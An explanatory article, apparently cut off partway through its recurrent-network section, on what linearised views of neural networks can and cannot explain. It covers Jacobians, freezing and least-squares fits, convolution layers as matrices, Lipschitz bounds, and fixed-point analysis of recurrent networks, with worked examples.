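# What linearised views of neural networks can and cannot explain

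## What does it mean to treat a neural network as linear?

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it might turn the pixels of an image into scores for possible labels, or a numerical code for a passage of text into scores for possible next words. It alternates between multiplying by a matrix, whose entries (the weights) come from training, and applying a simple nonlinear operation, such as replacing every negative number with zero.

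Linear algebra gives a thorough account of matrices, including when they can be inverted, how to break them into simpler pieces and which directions they amplify. No comparable theory covers long chains in which matrices alternate with nonlinear steps. Researchers therefore often remove the nonlinear steps, hold them fixed or approximate them, so that only a matrix remains. This is usually called linearisation, a term that covers several procedures that turn the same network into different matrices.

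A function f is linear if adding two inputs adds their outputs, so that f(u + v) = f(u) + f(v), and scaling an input scales its output by the same factor. Every linear function between lists of numbers is multiplication by some matrix W. Adding a constant vector b, the bias, gives an affine function, Wx + b. Many papers call both "linear". Linear functions are useful in practice because one can split the output into a contribution from each part of the input, and each contribution stays the same whatever the other parts are.

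### The parts of a network

A basic layer computes φ(Wx + b), where the activation function φ acts on each entry, or unit, separately. The most common simple choice is ReLU(u) = max(0, u), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A feed-forward layer consists of two affine steps with an activation function between them, W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) uses it as one of the two building blocks of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A network made only of feed-forward layers is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP.

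The other building block is attention. A transformer represents a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own vector xᵢ, and attention moves information between them. For tokens i and j it computes a score sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) / √d, where W_Q and W_K are weight matrices and d is the length of the vectors they produce. The softmax function then turns the scores for token i into positive weights that sum to one:

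αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The output for token i is Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ, a weighted average of the token vectors after multiplication by a third matrix, W_V. All of the nonlinearity is in the weights α. If those weights are fixed, the rest is matrix multiplication. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is based on this observation.

Transformers also normalise. LayerNorm subtracts from a vector x the mean μ of its entries and divides by their spread:

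LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here σ² is the variance of the entries, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. A common variant, RMSNorm, does not subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square. Both versions give the next layer a vector of standard size. Doubling x therefore leaves the result almost unchanged, whereas a linear function would double it.

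Addition connects the layers of a transformer. In the arrangement that Yang and colleagues describe as the current standard, each layer takes a normalised copy of the token's vector, computes something from it, and adds the result to the original: y = x + layer(norm(x)). The running vector, called the residual stream, equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. No activation function acts on the sum itself, so this is the one part of a transformer that is linear without approximation.

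Almost every linearised view of a neural network uses the Jacobian. The Jacobian J of a function f at a point x is the matrix of its partial derivatives, Jᵢⱼ = ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ. It gives the best linear estimate of how a small change δ in the input changes the output: f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ. The Jacobian of a chain of layers is the product of the layers' Jacobians.

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks a particular set of perpendicular input directions, which it maps to perpendicular output directions. The largest, called the spectral norm, is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. If a few singular values are large and the rest are small, the output depends mainly on the input's components along a few directions. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports this pattern for the Jacobians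 of language-model layers, with a sharp peak in the top singular values and very similar profiles across inputs.

### Why stacked matrices collapse

Without the nonlinear steps, depth adds nothing to what a network can compute. Substituting one affine layer into another gives

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂),

which is a single affine layer whose weight matrix and bias one can write down in advance, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) does. The same substitution works for a hundred layers. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) checks the identity numerically by passing random data through two linear layers and through their product; the results agree to within 1.78 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error.

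A matrix that comes after a ReLU cannot merge with the matrix before it, because ReLU is not additive. For example, ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) equals 1, while ReLU(1 − 1) equals 0. One kink per unit is enough to change what the network can represent. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (Ye, 2026) notes that a network with affine activation functions can represent only affine functions of its input, whereas a single hidden layer with a suitable activation function and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) describes the choice of activation function as a compromise. The function must be nonlinear enough to keep the layers from collapsing into one, but its derivative should stay close to 1, as the identity's is, because training relies on derivatives passing through many layers.

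A deep linear network computes a function that a single linear layer could compute, but it trains differently, and its training behaviour is surprisingly rich. For example, two scalar weights a and w in sequence compute awx, which one weight could compute alone, but gradient descent on the pair follows a different path from gradient descent on the single weight.

### Five procedures under one name

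Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, separate two kinds of linearisation that are easy to confuse because both produce something with "linear" in its name. Deleting every activation function gives a deep linear network, f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x. It is linear in the input x. It is not linear in the weights, which multiply one another. Expanding the network in its weights does the reverse. One keeps all the activation functions, picks a starting setting θ₀ of the weights, and retains only the first-order term of the Taylor series:

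f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights. This linearised network responds linearly to changes in θ but can be as curved in x as the original. Its training depends only on inner products of these gradients at pairs of inputs, the neural tangent kernel. How good the approximation is depends on how far the weights travel: *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) bounds the error by a constant times the square of the distance from θ₀.

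Other procedures start from a trained network and leave its weights unchanged. Differentiating the network at one input gives the Jacobian, which describes how the output responds to small changes around that input. Freezing also starts from a single input, but freezing means running the network on that input, recording the value of every nonlinear factor (the attention weights, the normalisation denominators, the gates inside activation functions), and treating those values as constants. The resulting function is linear and reproduces the network's output on that input.

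Freezing a gate and differentiating through it can give different slopes, as the activation function Swish shows. Swish is u · σ(u), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) acts as a gate between 0 and 1. At u = 1 the gate is 0.731, so the output is also 0.731. Freezing the gate gives the linear function 0.731u, which matches Swish at that point. The true derivative there is 0.928, because raising u also opens the gate further. The frozen slope therefore underestimates the effect of a small change in u, while multiplying u by the derivative gives 0.928 instead of the correct output. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) applies freezing to whole language models and calls the resulting matrix the detached Jacobian. This matrix reproduces the model's output almost exactly at the chosen input but, as Golden stresses, not at nearby inputs. For ReLU, the two procedures agree away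 from the kink, because the gate is either on or off and a small enough change in the input does not switch it.

Fitting, finally, ignores the network's internals. One collects many inputs x with their outputs y and looks for the affine function with the smallest mean squared error. Ordinary least squares gives the answer in closed form:

W = Cov(y, x) Cov(x)⁻¹,  b = E[y] − W E[x]

where Cov is covariance and E the average over the inputs. The usual score is the share of variance explained, which is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of y. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, show that one can compute W directly from an MLP's weights, with no data at all, if one assumes that the inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with known mean and covariance.

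For an MLP with one hidden layer, the four procedures that yield a matrix acting on the input all give W₂DW₁, where D is a diagonal matrix with one entry per hidden unit. They differ only in D. Deleting the activation functions sets every entry to 1. Differentiating sets each entry to the unit's slope at the chosen input, and freezing sets it to the value of the unit's gate at that input. A least-squares fit to Gaussian inputs sets it to the unit's slope averaged over those inputs.

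### A worked example

Take a network with one input and two hidden units,

f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1),

and let x range evenly over the interval from 0 to 2. Below x = 1 only the first unit is on and f(x) = x. Above x = 1 both are on and f(x) = 3x − 2. The graph is a straight line of slope 1 that bends upward, at x = 1, into a line of slope 3.

The network f(x) = x + 2 ReLU(x − 1), with x uniform on [0, 2], can be linearised in several ways. Deleting the activation function gives x + 2(x − 1) = 3x − 2, which is correct on the upper half of the interval but wrong on the lower half, where some of its outputs are negative. The Jacobian is just the slope of f, which is 1 for inputs below the bend at x = 1 and 3 for inputs above it. The least-squares line has slope 2, because the covariance of x and f(x) is 2/3 and the variance of x is 1/3. Since x averages 1 and f(x) averages 1.5, the line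 is 2x − 0.5. It accounts for 16/12 of the 17/12 variance of f(x), or 94%.

| | Output at x = 0.5 | Slope at x = 0.5 | Output at x = 1.5 | Slope at x = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network f | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Activations deleted, 3x − 2 | −0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Tangent at x = 0.5, the line x | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Least-squares line, 2x − 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |

The least-squares line gives exactly the right output at both of these inputs, but its slope is wrong everywhere on the interval because the network never has slope 2. According to the line, raising x by 0.1 increases the output by 0.2, but the real increase is 0.1 below the bend and 0.3 above it. A high share of explained variance is therefore evidence that a line fits the network's outputs well, not that it correctly predicts how they change. This matters in interpretability research, where the usual question is what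 would happen if some quantity inside a network were altered.

The fitted slope of 2 equals the average of the two true slopes. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that the least-squares matrix equals the average Jacobian for Gaussian inputs, under mild conditions on the function. The inputs in the example are not Gaussian, but the fitted and average slopes agree because the interval is symmetric around the bend. If x ranges from 0 to 3 instead, the average slope is 2.33 and the fitted slope is 2.48. Neither average is the slope at any particular input. Yan and colleagues call the fitted matrix a "statistical compromise slope", which seems an apt description.

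A linear fit that is only a compromise can still find directions on which the network depends. Belrose and Rigg fitted a linear map to an MLP that classifies handwritten digits, computed the map's singular directions, and erased those directions from the test images. Erasing four of them brought the original network's accuracy below 50%, and erasing all ten brought it close to chance, although people could still read the digits. This intervention showed that the original network depended on those directions, which the quality of the fit could not have established.

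Expanding f in its weights is different, because the approximation is still a bent function of x. The linearised network can reweight the features present at its starting point, but it cannot move them. For example, the multiplier v = 2 and the bend position c = 1 of the second unit can be treated as weights. The linearised network predicts the effect of changing v exactly, because f depends linearly on v. If c changes from 1 to 1.5, the linearised network gives the correct output, 3, at x = 2, but at x = 1.2 it gives 0.6 when the true output is 1.2. It still bends at x = 1, where the original network did, and adds a downward jump there. The square-of-distance bound does not help at points like x = 1.2, because it needs derivatives that change gradually with the weights.

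### Linear in which coordinates?

Whether a function is linear also depends on how we define addition. Cubing positive numbers is nonlinear under ordinary addition. But the cube of a product is the product of the cubes, so cubing is linear if we define the "sum" of two numbers as their product. In logarithmic coordinates, cubing is multiplication by 3.

*Who Said Neural Networks Aren't Linear?* (Berman, Hallak and Shocher, 2025) presents networks that are exactly linear under redefined addition and scaling. Each network computes f(x) = h⁻¹(A g(x)), where A is a matrix and g and h are invertible neural networks. The sum of two inputs u and v is defined as g⁻¹(g(u) + g(v)). Scaling is defined in the same way, and the operations on outputs use h instead of g. Because f is linear under these operations, tools such as the singular value decomposition apply to it. When g and h are the same network,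 the matrices for successive steps can be multiplied into one. The paper uses this to compress a 100-step image generator into a single step, with a mean squared difference of 0.0003 between the two sets of images.

The method applies to networks designed or retrained in this form, which restricts the functions they can represent. The inputs that f sends to zero must make up a linear subspace in the new coordinates, so no such network can send exactly three points to zero. Berman and colleagues also point out that when g and h are free to differ, they can absorb almost everything in A except its rank, the number of independent directions that it preserves. In the worked example, f keeps rising from 0 to 4 on the interval from 0 to 2, so one can choose f itself as g, leave the output coordinates alone, and set A = 1. This makes f linear in the new coordinates, but only by moving the bend into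 the definition of g.

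## What does writing a convolution as a matrix reveal?

A convolution layer is linear in its input under ordinary addition, so it can be written as a matrix. Programmers usually describe it instead as a small filter that slides over a signal or an image and computes a weighted sum with the same weights at every position. Writing the layer as a matrix lets us find its singular values, the largest of which is the most that the layer can amplify a change in its input.

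### From a sliding filter to a banded matrix

Take the filter (1, 2, 1) and a signal of four samples. Each output is twice the sample at that position plus its two neighbours, so the second output is x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃. At the ends of the signal one neighbour is missing. Zero padding puts a 0 in its place, while wrap-around (or circular) padding takes the sample from the opposite end. The two matrices are:

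```
zero padding        wrap-around
 2  1  0  0          2  1  0  1
 1  2  1  0          1  2  1  0
 0  1  2  1          0  1  2  1
 0  0  1  2          1  0  1  2
```

Every diagonal of a convolution matrix is constant because the filter has the same weights at every position. Such a matrix is called a Toeplitz matrix. The zero-padded matrix is also banded, meaning that its nonzero entries lie close to the main diagonal. In the wrap-around matrix, each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. This makes it circulant, a special kind of Toeplitz matrix. Linear recurrent models of sequences also become Toeplitz matrices when unrolled over time.

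For an image, we first join the rows of pixels into one long vector. The matrix then has one block for each pair of image rows. Each block is a Toeplitz matrix and depends only on the offset between the two rows, so the whole matrix is called "doubly block Toeplitz". Most layers also have several numbers per pixel, called channels, such as the red, green and blue values in a photograph. Each entry of the matrix then becomes a small matrix that mixes channels.

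A 3 × 3 filter with 64 input and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights, but its matrix for a 32 × 32 image has 65,536 rows and as many columns, or about 4.3 billion entries. Computing the singular values of a matrix that size directly is impractical, so researchers look for ways to exploit its repeated weights.

### Wrap-around padding and the Fourier transform

A circulant matrix applies the same filter at every position. If the input is a sampled wave that completes a whole number of cycles over the signal, the output is a wave of the same frequency, though its height may change and it may be shifted. In complex notation, each such wave is an eigenvector, meaning that the matrix only multiplies it by a number, its eigenvalue. The eigenvalues are the Fourier transform of the filter.

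For the filter (1, 2, 1), the eigenvalue at frequency ω is 2 + 2 cos ω. With four samples, the frequencies are 0, π/2, π and 3π/2, so the eigenvalues are 4, 2, 0 and 2. These are also the singular values, because the matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. The matrix multiplies a constant signal by 4 and maps the alternating signal (1, −1, 1, −1) to zero.

Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, extended this to images with many channels. For an n × n image with m channels, the Fourier transform splits the large matrix into n² matrices of size m × m, one per frequency. The singular values of these smaller matrices, taken together, are exactly those of the layer. Computing them takes on the order of n²m²(m + log n) steps, compared with n⁶m³ for the direct method, and needs only two lines of code. Sedghi and colleagues applied the method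 to a trained ResNet, a widely used image classifier, and found that the layers nearest the input had the largest norms and that most layers had at least 10,000 singular values of 1 or more.

### Bounds for zero padding

Zero padding cuts a wave off at the edges, so waves are no longer eigenvectors. The matrix for (1, 2, 1) is still simple enough that its eigenvalues have a formula, 2 + 2 cos(kπ/5) for k = 1 to 4, which gives 3.618, 2.618, 1.382 and 0.382. None of these is zero, so the zero-padded layer is invertible, unlike the wrap-around layer, whose matrix differs only in two corner entries.

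General filters have no such formula, and Sedghi and colleagues offer the wrap-around singular values as an approximation. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (Yi, 2020) proves that the average error shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the image grows. But a small average error does not guarantee a small error in the largest singular value, and the wrap-around norm can be too small. For the filter (−1, 2, −1) on three samples, wrap-around padding gives a spectral norm of 3 and zero padding gives 3.414. A guaranteed bound has to cover every frequency, including those that do not complete a whole number of cycles across the signal. For this filter, the bound is the maximum of 2 − 2 cos ω, which is 4, at ω = π.

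Searching all frequencies takes a lot of computation when there are many channels. Singla and Feizi's *Fantastic Four* (2019) avoids the search by rearranging the filter's weights into four matrices. The layer's largest singular value is at most √(hw) times the smallest of their spectral norms, where h and w are the filter's height and width. The computation needed for this bound does not depend on the size of the image.

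Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba tightened this bound in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) by treating the weights as a single four-dimensional array and using its spectral norm, N. The layer's true norm lies between N and √(hw) N under either kind of padding. In one dimension the factor is √w. For (1, 2, 1), N is √6, so the norm must lie between 2.449 and 4.243. The norms under the two kinds of padding, 3.618 and 4, are both in this range.

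On random filters, the bound from Grishina and colleagues exceeded the true norm by 1% to 13%, while the *Fantastic Four* bound exceeded it by 65% to 165%. On a trained 18-layer ResNet, the Grishina bound was within 25% of the true norm for all but two layers. Its largest error was 82%, in the first layer. Penalising large values of the bound during training lengthened each pass through the data from 141.0 to 143.6 seconds.

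Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, get closer to the true norm with Gram iteration, which repeatedly replaces a matrix by its transpose times itself. Each step squares all the singular values, so the largest soon dominates, and taking the matching root of the resulting matrix's overall size gives an upper bound. For the zero-padded (1, 2, 1) matrix, the successive bounds are 4.69, 3.86, 3.65 and 3.62. The more familiar power iteration, which repeatedly applies the layer to a vector, approaches the norm from below, so stopping early does not give an upper bound. However, Gram iteration needs a lot of memory. In the timing test by Grishina and colleagues, both it and the exact Fourier method ran out of memory.

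### What the norms are for

The spectral norm limits how much a layer can amplify noise. A disturbance of length 0.1 in the input to the zero-padded (1, 2, 1) layer changes the output by at most 0.3618. The same singular values also affect training, because the gradients that update the weights pass backwards through the transposed matrix. If all the singular values are close to 1, signals neither explode nor fade in either direction. This is why orthogonal initialisation starts each weight matrix with all its singular values equal.

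Engineers can also limit the norms during training. Sedghi and colleagues trained a 32-layer ResNet to classify the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, and every 100 steps they lowered any singular value above a chosen cap to that cap. A cap of 0.5 reduced the error rate from 6.2% to 5.3%, but a cap of 0.1 raised it to 6.7%, presumably because the layers could no longer pass on enough of the signal.

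Certified robustness depends on a true upper bound on how fast a classifier's scores can change with its input. Suppose the top score leads the runner-up by M, and this lead can change by at most L per unit of change in the input. Then no disturbance smaller than M/L can change the classification. The guarantee is invalid if L is an underestimate, and a large overestimate makes M/L too small to be useful.

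### Why norms do not simply multiply

Certification requires the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, which is the smallest L such that two outputs are never more than L times as far apart as their inputs. For a single matrix, this is the spectral norm. For a network, the simplest upper bound is the product of the spectral norms of all its matrices. This bound holds because ReLU never moves two values further apart.

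A network with one input and two hidden units shows what the product misses:

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|

The first matrix is the column (1, −1) and the second is the row (1, 1). Their product is 0, so without the activation functions the output would not depend on the input. Each matrix has spectral norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2. The true Lipschitz constant is 1, since |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0.

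The product of norms is too high because the two matrices cannot both amplify by their maximum at once. The first matrix sends every input to a multiple of (1, −1), while the second amplifies vectors along the perpendicular direction (1, 1) the most. ReLU can switch a unit off, but it cannot turn (1, −1) fully into (1, 1). If d₁ and d₂ are the slopes of the two units, the slope of the network is d₁ − d₂. Deleting the activation functions sets both to 1, which gives a network slope of 0. Letting each vary independently between 0 and 1 gives a largest slope of 1.

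Deleting the activation functions made this network look less sensitive than it is, but it can also make a network look more sensitive. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compared two image classifiers, AlexNet and GoogleNet, with and without their ReLUs. The largest measured ratio of output change to input change was higher without them. The collapsed matrix is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on a network's sensitivity.

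*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes further reasons why the product is loose. The same function can have many different products. In the network for |x|, multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 100 and dividing its outgoing weight by 100 leaves the output unchanged but raises the product from 2 to about 100. The product also includes the weights of units that never switch on. For example, ReLU(−1000 ReLU(1000x)) is zero for every x, yet its product is a million. Finally, the product leaves out biases, which can affect the slope. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − c) has a maximum slope of 1 when c is positive and is zero everywhere when c = 0, but the product is 2 in both cases.

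### How large the gap is in trained networks

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with two weight matrices, so no polynomial-time method is known. But when a network has only two inputs, one can search a grid of input points for the steepest slope. They did this for trained networks with 20 units per layer and compared the result with the product of norms and with their own bound, SeqLip.

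| Weight matrices | Product of norms | SeqLip | Steepest slope found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The product grows enormously with depth, even though the true sensitivity hardly grows. For each activation layer separately, SeqLip finds the slopes between 0 and 1 that best align the directions amplified by the matrices on either side. It gives exactly 1 for |x|. With ten matrices, its estimate is one-eighth of the product but still 144 times the steepest slope found.

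For large networks the product is almost meaningless. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared it with the largest Jacobian norm at sampled images for ResNet50, a 50-layer classifier. The product was about 40 orders of magnitude larger. Sampling gives only a lower bound, so the true maximum could be much higher than the sampled one. To check, they took the 1,000 images with the highest norms in a smaller ResNet and tested a million blends of them. The norms rose by less than a factor of two. This suggests that the sampled value is much nearer than the product to the sensitivity that matters in practice, though it does not rule out a much higher norm elsewhere.

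Transformers are even harder to bound. Khromov and Singh could not compute a product for one, because standard attention multiplies functions of the input together and has no finite global bound. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) modifies the architecture and caps the weight norms so that a bound exists. A 145-million-parameter model trained this way to competitive accuracy had a bound of 10²⁶⁴, while its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160. Activation size is not the same as sensitivity, but activations this small give no reason to think the function is anywhere near as steep as the bound allows.

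### What tracking the activations recovers

Tighter methods use the fact that a ReLU's output changes by between 0 and 1 times the change in its input. LipSDP, which the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes, writes this as a quadratic inequality for each unit and finds the smallest L that the inequalities guarantee. It also gives exactly 1 for |x|. The search is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation over matrices that becomes very slow for deep networks.

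Part of the improvement comes from rescaling the units, which doesn't change the network's output. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, Kuang and colleagues report a product of norms of 26.78 and a semidefinite bound of 17.88, which took nearly five minutes to compute. Rescaling the units to minimise the product lowered it to 21.94 in 31 seconds. They also show that the product can work well if training takes it into account. They used sine and cosine activations and a cap on the product to train autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. These had lower reconstruction error than rivals built on semidefinite bounds at every level of compression tested.

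Considering only inputs near one image helps much more, because many units then cannot switch, so their slopes are known. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, track the range of values each unit can take. They measure changes by their largest single entry instead of their length. On a network small enough to compute the true value exactly, their bound was 12.28, compared with a true value of 12.13 and a product of 24.31. For a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, their bound averaged 1.05 million, compared with 365 million for the product, and took about 30 seconds to compute. Some of that reduction comes from covering only nearby inputs, whereas the product must hold for all inputs, and a bound of a million is still too large to certify much.

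Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, combine local ranges with semidefinite bounds. They work through the network one layer at a time, so the computation required grows only in proportion to depth. As the region around an input shrinks, their bound approaches the spectral norm of the Jacobian at the region's centre. In a ReLU network, this happens because the region eventually becomes too small for any unit to switch, so the network is affine there and its layers merge into a single matrix.

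## What does unrolling a recurrent network explain?

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a running vector, the hidden state, which it updates at every step with the same weights. Running it for 50 steps is like passing a signal through 50 identical layers. Without a nonlinearity, the update is

h(t) = A h(t−1) + B x(t),

where x(t) is the input at step t, and A and B are fixed matrices. If h(0) = 0, substituting each step into the next gives h(2) = AB x(1) + B x(2), then h(3) = A²B x(1) + AB x(2) + B x(3), and so on. This substitution, known as unrolling, produces a single matrix that acts on the whole sequence:

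```
          x(1)   x(2)   x(3)   x(4)
h(1)      B      0      0      0
h(2)      AB     B      0      0
h(3)      A²B    AB     B      0
h(4)      A³B    A²B    AB     B
```

The entries above the diagonal are zero because a later input cannot affect an earlier state. Every diagonal is constant, as in a convolution matrix. An input from k steps ago reaches the present state through AᵏB, so the powers of A determine how long its influence lasts.

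### Memory and gradients

Suppose A is a single number. If A is 0.9, about 0.5% of a signal (0.9⁵⁰) is left after 50 steps. If A is 1.1, the signal grows 117-fold. For a larger matrix, the state can usually be split into independent patterns, or modes, and each step multiplies each mode by its own eigenvalue λ. A decaying mode falls to 37% of its size after 1/|ln|λ|| steps, which is 9.5 steps for λ = 0.9 and about 1,000 for λ = 0.999. Keeping information for hundreds of steps therefore requires an eigenvalue whose size is very close to 1.

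Eigenvalues describe how a signal behaves in the long run, but it can behave differently over the first few steps. The only eigenvalue of the matrix with rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.9) is 0.9, yet a signal that enters the second coordinate grows to almost four times its original size in the first coordinate over about ten steps before it fades.

Training depends on the same powers of A. To compute how an early state affected a later error, training multiplies the gradient by the transpose of A once for each step back in time. With an eigenvalue of 0.9, the gradient shrinks to 0.5% of its size over 50 steps, and the network learns almost nothing about the early input. With an eigenvalue of 1.1, it grows 117-fold, which can wreck the weights in a single update. These problems are called vanishing and exploding gradients, and *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov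 and Bengio, 2012) credits Bengio and colleagues' 1994 work with describing them.

With an activation function, the Jacobian of one step becomes AD, where D is a diagonal matrix of the units' slopes. The slope of tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1, is at most 1, and the slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4. Pascanu and colleagues conclude that gradients must vanish if the largest eigenvalue of A is below 1 for tanh, or below 4 for the sigmoid.

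Their proof, however, bounds the spectral norm of A, which can be much larger than any eigenvalue. The matrix ((2, −2), (2, −2)) has only zero eigenvalues, and its square is zero, so a linear recurrence loses every input within two steps. With tanh restored, a steady input can hold the second unit where tanh is flat and the first unit near zero, where the slope is 1. Small changes in the first unit then double at every step. A spectral norm below 1 for tanh (or 4 for the logistic sigmoid) is sufficient for gradients to vanish, but this matrix has a norm of 4.

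The linear case also suggested a remedy for exploding gradients. With one weight w and no input, the state after t steps is h(t) = wᵗh(0). For w = 1.1, t = 50 and h(0) = 1, the first derivative of h(t) with respect to w is about 5,300 and the second about 238,000. Pascanu and colleagues infer that where gradients explode, the error surface has a steep wall, and an ordinary gradient step there lands far away. Their solution, gradient clipping, shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a threshold.

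Clipping does not help with vanishing gradients. Penalising large weights makes the problem worse, because it shrinks the eigenvalues and makes all stored information fade exponentially. Two network designs that address the problem follow directly from the eigenvalue argument. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, contains recurrent connections with a fixed weight of 1 (*A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning*, 2015). In *Learning Longer Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mikolov, Joulin and colleagues (2014) kept part of an ordinary recurrent matrix close to the identity and obtained language-modelling results similar to those of the more complicated LSTM.

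### What tanh changes

Take a network with one unit and no input,

h(t) = tanh(1.1 h(t−1)).

Near zero, tanh(u) is almost equal to u, so the linear approximation there is h(t) = 1.1 h(t−1). It predicts that a state of 0.01 will reach 1.17 after 50 steps and keep growing. The actual state never passes 0.503, because tanh(1.1h) equals h at that value and the state stops changing. Negative starting values end at −0.503.

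The network therefore stores one bit, the sign of its starting state, for as long as it runs. The state of a linear recurrence with a single unit can decay to zero, grow without limit or preserve the exact size of its input, but it cannot settle at one of two values, as this network does.

At the resting points ±0.503, the slope of the update is 0.82, so a small disturbance shrinks by 18% at each step. Over 50 steps, the derivative of the final state with respect to the starting state is about 0.00005, whereas linearising at zero gave 117. The gradient has vanished and the exact starting value is lost, but the network still stores the bit. Near zero, small differences grow instead. Starting states of 0.001 and −0.001 end up 1.006 apart, 503 times their original separation, because they lead to different resting points. Pascanu and colleagues identify crossing from the states that lead to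 one resting point into those that lead to another as a sufficient condition for gradients to explode.

An input must also pass a threshold to switch the state from 0.503 to −0.503. If the input is added inside the tanh, a pulse of −0.5 moves the state from 0.503 to 0.05, and it then climbs back. A pulse of −0.6 moves it to −0.05, and it then continues down to −0.503.

### Linearising around fixed points

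A fixed point is a state that an update leaves unchanged. The network above has an unstable fixed point at zero and stable ones at ±0.503. The stable points are the two memories, and the unstable point is the boundary between them. Three linear approximations, one at each fixed point, explain the network fairly well, but a single one misdescribes it.

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, turned this into a method for trained networks with hundreds of units. They define the velocity F(h) as the rate at which the network's state h changes. Starting from many states that the network visits in normal use, they use numerical optimisation to search for states where ½|F(h)|² is zero or very small. They then compute the Jacobian at each of these points and inspect its eigenvalues. The linear description is useful wherever the linear term of the Taylor expansion is larger than both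 the constant and quadratic terms. This can hold even at "slow points", where the state still changes slightly.

Sussillo and Barak trained a 1,000-unit network to store three bits, each of which an input pulse could set to +1 or −1. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable and corresponded to the eight possible memories. Sixteen were saddles, unstable along one direction and stable along the rest, and the remaining two had no obvious role. To check that the network used the saddles, they gradually increased the size of a pulse meant to flip one bit. The network's state passed closer to a saddle as the pulse grew, and once the pulse was large enough, the state moved to the other memory. The saddle lies on the boundary between the two memories, as zero does in the one-unit network.

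The method also worked at some distance from the fixed points, where one might expect it to fail. A 200-unit network produced sine waves at 51 different frequencies, and its state circled a fixed point in each cycle. The eigenvalues at the fixed points closely predicted the frequencies because the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic term along every path.

A third network had to output the average of the last two input pulses. Sussillo and Barak replaced its dynamics with a set of linear systems, always using the one from the nearest of 2,000 slow points. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing a new pulse and 0.074 for moving the older pulse into its new place. The second figure means a typical error of about 0.27 on values of order 1. The linear systems capture the mechanism but would be a poor substitute for the network. Sussillo and Barak also note that they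 deliberately chose simple tasks, and that it was unclear whether the method would work on harder ones.

### A line of fixed points in sentiment networks

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained LSTMs and three other kinds of recurrent network on a more realistic task, deciding whether a review is positive or negative. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, about 500 approximate fixed points lay along a curve. With no input, the state moved quickly to the curve and then almost stopped. Positive words pushed it towards one end, negative words towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it. This arrangement, called a line attractor, lets a network store a running total.

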